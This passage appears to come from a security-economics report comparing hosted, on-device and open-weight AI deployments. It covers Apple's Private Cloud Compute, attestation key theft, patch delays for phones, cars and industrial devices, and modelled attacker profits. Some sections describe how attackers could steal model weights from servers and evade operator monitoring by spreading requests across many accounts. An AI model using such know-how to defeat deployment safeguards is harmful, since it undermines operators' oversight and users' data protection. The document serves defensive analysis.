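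A chip maker may take time to revoke a stolen key even after someone reports it. Sakurai argues that an owner can act faster by withdrawing its own certificate. Intel's scheme is weaker here because its draft specification, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), includes no built-in way to revoke an endorsement. It relies instead on an expiry date, which Intel's tool sets at five years by default, though the draft recommends shorter periods. Under that default, if a cloud company sold a server after a year and had no other way to withdraw the endorsement, the buyer could pose as the company for the remaining four years.

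A thief could also extract a key before a server reaches the data centre. Sakurai suggests resetting the machine on arrival, so that information taken earlier can no longer produce valid reports.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), introduced in 2024, runs AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* states that one of the system's requirements is *non-targetability*, meaning that an attacker should not be able to target particular users' data without attempting to compromise the system broadly. Three parts of the design support this requirement.

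Apple says it photographs the components of each server before sealing it and inspects the server again at the data centre, with an outside observer monitoring the process. This should make it harder to insert interposers into many servers through the supply chain. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address, and the system that chooses a server doesn't know whose request it is handling. An attacker who controls one server therefore can't direct a chosen person's requests to it. Apple also records its server software in a public log that nobody can secretly rewrite, and phones send requests only to servers that prove they run a logged version. Anyone who changed the software to spy on one user would have to publish the change.

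Suppose Apple's Private Cloud Compute had 10,000 servers, each request went to one at random, and tampering with a server cost $20,000. An attacker who spent $200,000 to tamper with ten servers would see 0.1% of requests. For someone who made 20 requests a day, that would be one request every 50 days on average. To see half of that person's requests, the attacker would have to tamper with 5,000 servers, at a cost of $100 million. An attacker who could steer the person's requests to a chosen server would need to tamper with only that one.

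Random routing gives less protection against an attacker who will take any user's data. If PCC handled 100 million requests a day, the same ten servers would process 100,000 of them. Random routing doesn't protect the weights at all, because every server, or small group of servers, that runs a model needs a copy. Cloud Security Alliance's *Apple Intelligence Private Cloud Compute (PCC) Initial Threat Modeling* notes that PCC's hardware can protect Apple's models as well as users' data. To protect the models, that hardware has to withstand an attack on any one server.

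PCC originally ran only on Apple's own chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a version on Google Cloud that uses NVIDIA graphics chips and Intel's TDX, which TEE.fail defeated. Apple adds a ledger of all the hardware in this fleet. If phones or Apple's systems check the ledger, they should reject a forger's own server. Attestation of the most sensitive components depends on at least two independent vendors, so one stolen key shouldn't be enough to forge it. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview.

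Most of this is Apple's own account, and outsiders have much less evidence about the hardware than about the software. Apple publishes the server software for inspection and pays researchers who find flaws, so outsiders can test some claims directly. In *PCC* (2024), a review of the original design, Trail of Bits called non-targetability a new idea in machine learning and thought it would also limit the damage from hardware leaks. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software on the phone, sent their own requests and measured the model's performance. Their work is independent evidence about the phone's side of the system, but it can't show whether somebody has tampered with a server. Apple (2025) also published a report on the system that prepares the servers, in which its management vouches for its own controls during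 the year to July 2025.

### Who could carry out such an attack

A physical attack on a large cloud company is hardest for an outside intruder, who can't easily reach its servers. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) describes the physical protection at Amazon, Microsoft and Google as extremely robust. The intruder's best option is to take a key from their own server, but checks on who owns the server remove most of the key's value.

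A data-centre employee can reach the machines but may not control their software, and risks being caught on each visit. If that risk were 5%, the employee would have a 36% chance of tampering with 20 servers, one per visit, without being caught. One visit might still be enough to steal weights or a key from a machine that passes the ownership checks. Splitting physical and administrative access between different people would force the employee to find an accomplice.

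The cloud operator controls both the hardware and the software, and can vouch for its own machines. Tampering with each additional server would cost it little more than a technician's time, so of all attackers it comes closest to making physical attacks scalable. The main deterrent is that a cloud company caught spying on its customers could lose business worth far more than the data. Outside inspectors and a second root of trust that the operator doesn't control would make secret tampering harder.

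A state with legal power over the site may be able to make the operator or its staff help. Wombatech notes that it is unclear whether governments could compel cloud companies to attack their own protected machines. If they can, the state avoids the cost of breaking in, and a secrecy order would make exposure less likely. PCC's design would make it difficult to use such an order against one person, because the state would have to compromise many servers or change the routing and the published software, but stealing the model's weights might require access to only one server.

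## How cloud hosting and physical devices compare

Where a model runs affects every part of the attacker's calculation, including how long a weakness lasts after the defender discovers it. The table compares the three forms of deployment from the attacker's side.

| | Hosted model | Model on a device | Openly released weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | High for stealing well-guarded weights; varies widely for other attacks | Often low, because the attacker can buy units and experiment in private | Nothing for the weights; low for finding inputs that defeat them |
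| Variable cost | A fee and a share of an account | Low over a network; high if the attacker has to visit each device | Computing on the attacker's own copy; a fee on somebody else's |
| Possible replications | As many as the attacker can manage before the operator responds | Limited by the number of devices without the fix | No limit on a private copy |
| Detection probability | Highest, because the operator sees the requests | Almost zero on the attacker's own device; low on others unless they report back | Zero on a private copy; elsewhere it depends on the host |
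| Time to fix | Days to weeks in known cases | Weeks to years; never for some devices | Never, for copies already downloaded |
| Loss from one success | Possibly every user's data, or the secret weights | One device, unless it reveals something the others share | No secret weights to lose, but possibly the data of one host's users |

The variable cost of attacking devices depends mostly on whether the attack works remotely. Sending a malicious message to a million phones may cost no more than sending a million requests to a server, but physically opening a million phones would be prohibitively expensive.

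Detecting an exploit against a hosted model ends it if the operator fixes the flaw at once, but detection doesn't repair any physical devices.

### How fixes reach phones and cars

A fix reaches a device only after the maker releases it and the owner installs it. In *On-Device AI Doesn't Remove the Attack Surface. It Ships It*, the blogger Kumar uses "revocation horizon" to mean the time from the decision to change a model until the last device is running the change.

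Android security updates have taken longer to be released by phone makers and carriers than to reach phones after release. *Deploying Android Security Updates*, by Jones, Yen and colleagues, compared Google's monthly security bulletins with update announcements from the four largest US mobile carriers between 2015 and 2019. Makers and carriers took a median of 24 days to release an update after Google published it. In 2019 data from phones, the update took a median of 11 more days to arrive. About 70% of phones had it within two weeks of the carrier's announcement, but this counts only updates that the researchers saw arrive. The average phone model received 35% of the monthly updates, although later updates may have included the fixes it missed.

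Google has tried to shorten this process. One project separated the phone maker's code from the rest of Android, and phones with this design got updates after an average of 19 days instead of 26. Another lets owners update some parts of the system through Google's app store, without waiting for the maker or carrier. An AI model delivered this way, or inside an ordinary app, could avoid most of the first delay.

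Despite these improvements, updates still vary. In *Unveiling the Global Landscape of Android Security Updates*, Deng, Acar and colleagues (2026) examined 567,000 update records from 2014 to 2024 and found notable differences between manufacturers, device types and regions. They also judged that attackers could exploit about 90% of the vulnerabilities on unpatched phones with little difficulty and no action by the user.

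Apple sends updates directly to iPhones, but many owners put off installing a major new version. Apple released iOS 26 on 15 September 2025, and 66% of iPhones were running it after 150 days, according to 9to5Mac's *Are people updating to iOS 26?* (2026). After 265 days the share was 79%, according to MacRumors' *Apple Reveals How Many iPhones Were Running iOS 26 Before WWDC* (2026). The share of iPhones without iOS 26 halved about every 96 days over the first 150 days, then fell at a rate that would halve it in 165 days. These figures probably overstate how long owners would take to install a small security fix, which they may accept sooner than a new version that changes how their phone looks.

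Car recalls show how much remote updates can help. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, covers recalls by large car makers between 2010 and 2022 in its *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025). By the fifth quarter of a recall, makers had repaired 61% of the vehicles on average. Many of these repairs required new parts or a visit to a dealer.

Tesla's recall of about two million cars over its Autopilot driver-assistance system required neither, because Tesla sent the fix as an over-the-air update, according to Justia's *TESLA MODEL S 2013*. Tesla mailed letters to owners in February 2024. By the end of June, 94.4% of the cars had the fix, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025). The number of cars without it then fell from about 114,000 to 49,000 in three months, but took more than a year to halve again. The share with the fix reached 98.8% by the end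 of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). These counts come from Tesla, and NHTSA says it can't verify the numbers car makers report.

Some recalled vehicles go unrepaired because no fix is ready. NHTSA's *2025 annual recalls report* (2026) shows that between 2021 and 2025, manufacturers had a final fix within two months for 79% of recalls. Those recalls covered only 53% of the vehicles, so larger recalls tended to wait longer. Fewer owners may also respond after a delay. In the older data, manufacturers repaired about 80% of vehicles when a fix was ready within 60 days and about 50% when it took more than a year. Some of this gap may be due to the huge Takata air bag recall, which involved old cars and a shortage of parts.

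Repair rates also vary with vehicle age. For recalls from 2018 to 2022 in which the oldest car was no more than three years old, makers repaired 84% of vehicles. NHTSA reports a rate of 34% when the oldest car was four to nine years old and 63% when it was older. But its figures for individual model years show the opposite pattern, so it has probably swapped the two rows.

### Cameras, routers and factory equipment

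Updating a camera or router may not remove flaws that are already public. *AutoFirm* (2024) examined the libraries, or ready-made code, in the built-in software of internet-connected devices. About 80% of the known flaws had been public for at least four years when the maker published that software, so an owner who installed it promptly would still have had them. The count is based on the library versions in each device, so it may include some flaws that an attacker couldn't exploit there.

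Makers leave many older products without a working fix. *A Measurement Study on the (In)security of End-of-Life (EoL) Embedded Devices* (2021) found 97 vulnerable models among products whose makers had ended support. The makers had successfully fixed 28 of them. They fixed 11 of the 16 models that a public database listed as affected, but only 17 of the 81 that it didn't list, which suggests that publicity helps. The longest delay in the data from *Evaluating the Future Device Security Risk Indicator for Hundreds of IoT Devices* (2022) was 6,017 days, or about 16.5 years, which the camera maker Axis took to fix one flaw. This extreme case is weak evidence of Axis's usual speed.

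Factories have a better reason to patch slowly, because installing a patch may mean stopping production. Wang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Characterizing and Modeling Patching Practices of Industrial Control Systems*, tracked more than 100,000 industrial devices exposed to the internet. Operators upgraded fewer than 30% of them within 60 days of learning about a flaw, and usually waited for a planned shutdown.

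Waiting for the next planned shutdown can be sensible. Suppose a special shutdown costs $200,000, the next planned one is six months away, and an attack would cost the factory $5 million. If the chance of an attack is 0.5% a month, waiting is cheaper, at about $150,000 in expected losses. If criminals publish a tool that doubles the chance, waiting costs about $300,000 and the special shutdown is cheaper.

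### How quickly hosted services respond

The response times that hosted AI services have documented come from individual incidents, so they are weaker evidence of typical speed than the figures for phones and cars. The Cylance bypass allows a direct comparison, because the company fixed its cloud scoring within three days but home computers were reportedly still vulnerable after 51 days.

OpenAI took four weeks to stop the campaign against its models' hidden reasoning. Those four weeks include the time before OpenAI noticed the campaign, so they don't show how long the fix took, but only the total time matters to the attacker.

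An operator may also have good reasons not to rush a fix, since any mistake in it reaches every customer at once. If a new filter wrongly blocked 0.5% of requests to a service that handles 100 million a day, 500,000 requests would fail daily. Banning the attacker's accounts is quicker and affects fewer people, but it leaves the weakness for others to exploit.

### What slow patching is worth to an attacker

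Suppose an attack costs $50,000 to develop and earns $10 per use after variable costs. The attacker uses it 1,000 times a day, and the defender detects it after two days. By then the attacker has earned

2 × 1,000 × $10 = $20,000.

If the target is a hosted service and the operator fixes it at once, the attacker loses $30,000.

If the targets are devices, the income continues. Suppose owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable devices every 30 days, and use of the attack falls in proportion. After t days, the number of uses per day is

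1,000 × (1/2)^(t/30).

Added up over all future days, this comes to

1,000 × 30/ln 2 ≈ 43,300 uses.

(The natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.693, so a device stays vulnerable for 30/0.693, or about 43 days, on average.) These uses earn about $433,000, and the attacker's profit is

$20,000 + $433,000 − $50,000 = $403,000.

The next table varies the speed of patching and includes some measured rates. Cyentia's *Patching, Fast and Slow*, a study of how companies fix flaws, gives a halving time of 36 days for Microsoft systems and 369 days for network appliances. Operators fixed fewer than 30% of industrial devices in 60 days, which implies a halving time of more than about 117 days. The Android row uses the two median delays from Jones and colleagues.

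| What happens after detection | Income after detection | Attacker's total profit |
|---|---|---|
| The defender fixes everything at once | $0 | −$30,000 |
| Owners patch half every 2 days | $29,000 | −$1,000 |
| Half every 7 days | $101,000 | $71,000 |
| No fix for 24 days, then half every 11 days (Android) | $399,000 | $369,000 |
| Half every 30 days | $433,000 | $403,000 |
| Half every 36 days (Microsoft systems) | $519,000 | $489,000 |
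| Half every 117 days (industrial devices) | $1.69 million | $1.66 million |
| Half every 369 days (network appliances) | $5.32 million | $5.29 million |

The attacker breaks even after 5,000 uses, or five days at the full rate. If the maker takes more than three days after detection to release a fix, the attack is profitable however quickly owners install it. In the Android row, the attacker earns $240,000 during the wait for a release and $159,000 from slow installation, so the maker and carriers could do more than the owners to reduce the profit.

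A hosted service loses its advantage if it responds slowly. If the fix came 28 days after the first use, the attacker would make $230,000.

Assuming a constant halving time also underestimates how many devices stay unpatched in the long run. If flaws on Microsoft systems kept halving every 36 days, only about 0.1% would remain after a year, but Cyentia found about 15% still open on Microsoft and Mac systems. If 15% of devices never got the fix, the attacker in this example could keep earning $1,500 a day. Among Tesla's recalled cars, 1.2% still lacked the update after nearly two years, and at that share the attacker could earn about $120 a day.

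The assumption that use falls in proportion to the number of unpatched devices fits an attacker who reaches devices at random. An attacker who can identify unpatched devices in advance could keep up 1,000 uses a day until few were left. An attack that works only once on each device would run out of targets sooner.

### When hosting is the greater risk

A hosted service can be quick to repair, but one breach may affect all its users. Suppose a million people use an AI assistant, and a breach costs $100 for each person affected. If one system holds everybody's data and has a 1% chance of a breach each year, the expected loss is $1 million a year. If the data stay on a million separate devices, each with an independent 1% chance, the expected loss is the same. But the hosted service has a 1% chance each year of losing $100 million, while total losses across the devices would almost always be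 close to $1 million.

This difference matters to whoever pays for the losses. Schechter and Smith suggested that insurers hesitate to cover automated attacks on many organisations, because the claims would arrive together. They thought the risk might be greater if one company monitored all the insured organisations, since its defences might be the same everywhere.

Devices have this advantage only if their software and keys differ. If a single flaw or shared secret compromises all of them, the fleet can suffer the same $100 million loss as the hosted service and will take longer to repair. Similarly, a stolen attestation key can spread the damage from one server to customers who never used that server.

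Concentration also makes defence cheaper per user. An operator with a million users can spend $5 million a year on security, or $5 per user, and few phone owners could buy comparable protection for that price. Cloud hosting is therefore safer for many people in an ordinary year, although losses in its worst year could be much larger than with physical devices.

A hosted service is easier for remote attackers to reach than a device with no network connection, because the service has to accept requests from strangers. Attackers can also work from a country whose police won't cooperate with the victim's. Good monitoring can offset some of these advantages, but attackers can spread their activity over many accounts, as companies accused of distillation did.

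In the worked example, suppose the attacker buys 1,000 accounts for $5 each and uses each account once a day. If this delays detection from two days to 30, the attacker makes $245,000 instead of losing $30,000, even if the operator fixes the service as soon as it detects the attack. To prevent this, the operator has to look for patterns across accounts, since one request a day from one account would not seem unusual.

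### Mixed deployments

Some phones run a small model themselves and send harder requests to a server. The risk then depends mainly on v, the value of what an attacker can get without the server. Suppose that $9 of the $10 per use in the worked example requires the server, and that the server rejects devices without the fix as soon as the operator detects the attack, after two days. The attacker earns $20,000 in those two days, then $1 from each of the 43,300 later uses. The profit is about $13,300, compared with $403,000 if the phone did everything.

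This defence also cuts off honest owners who haven't updated, including those whose phones no longer get updates. The server can't rely on a phone's report alone to confirm that it has the fix, because an attacker may control the phone. For the same reason, the server should repeat any safety check done on the phone.

For a customer that runs an open model on its own servers, time to fix is the most important variable. The customer sees the requests and controls the machines, so it can respond as quickly as a cloud company, but nobody can force it to. Suppose 100 companies run the same vulnerable model server, and each is worth $1,000 a day to an attacker until it installs the fix. If 90 companies take two days and ten take 60 days, the attacker earns $180,000 from the first group and $600,000 from the second. The income from the ten slow companies could make an attack profitable even if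 it would lose money against the other 90 alone.

A weakness in the model itself may take even longer to fix. The publisher can release an improved version, but the customer has to test it with its own programs before switching. Until then, the customer can add a filter. A company that set up its model server and then left it alone may be as slow to update it as the owners of network appliances are to update theirs.

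For an offline industrial system, such as a model that inspects parts on a production line, the variable cost c usually determines whether an attack is profitable. If reaching each site costs $5,000 and a success earns $2,000, a criminal loses money at every site, however slowly the factories install patches. But if a maintenance contractor's infected laptop carries the attack to 50 sites for the same $5,000, the cost falls to $100 per site and the criminal makes $1,900 from each success. A saboteur who values stopping one factory at $1 million would pay $5,000 to reach a single site.

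The owner also has to make sure that the system is offline. Wang and colleagues could study more than 100,000 industrial devices because they were reachable from the internet, and an attacker can find them the same way. For such devices, c may be only a few cents, and time to fix becomes the deciding variable again.
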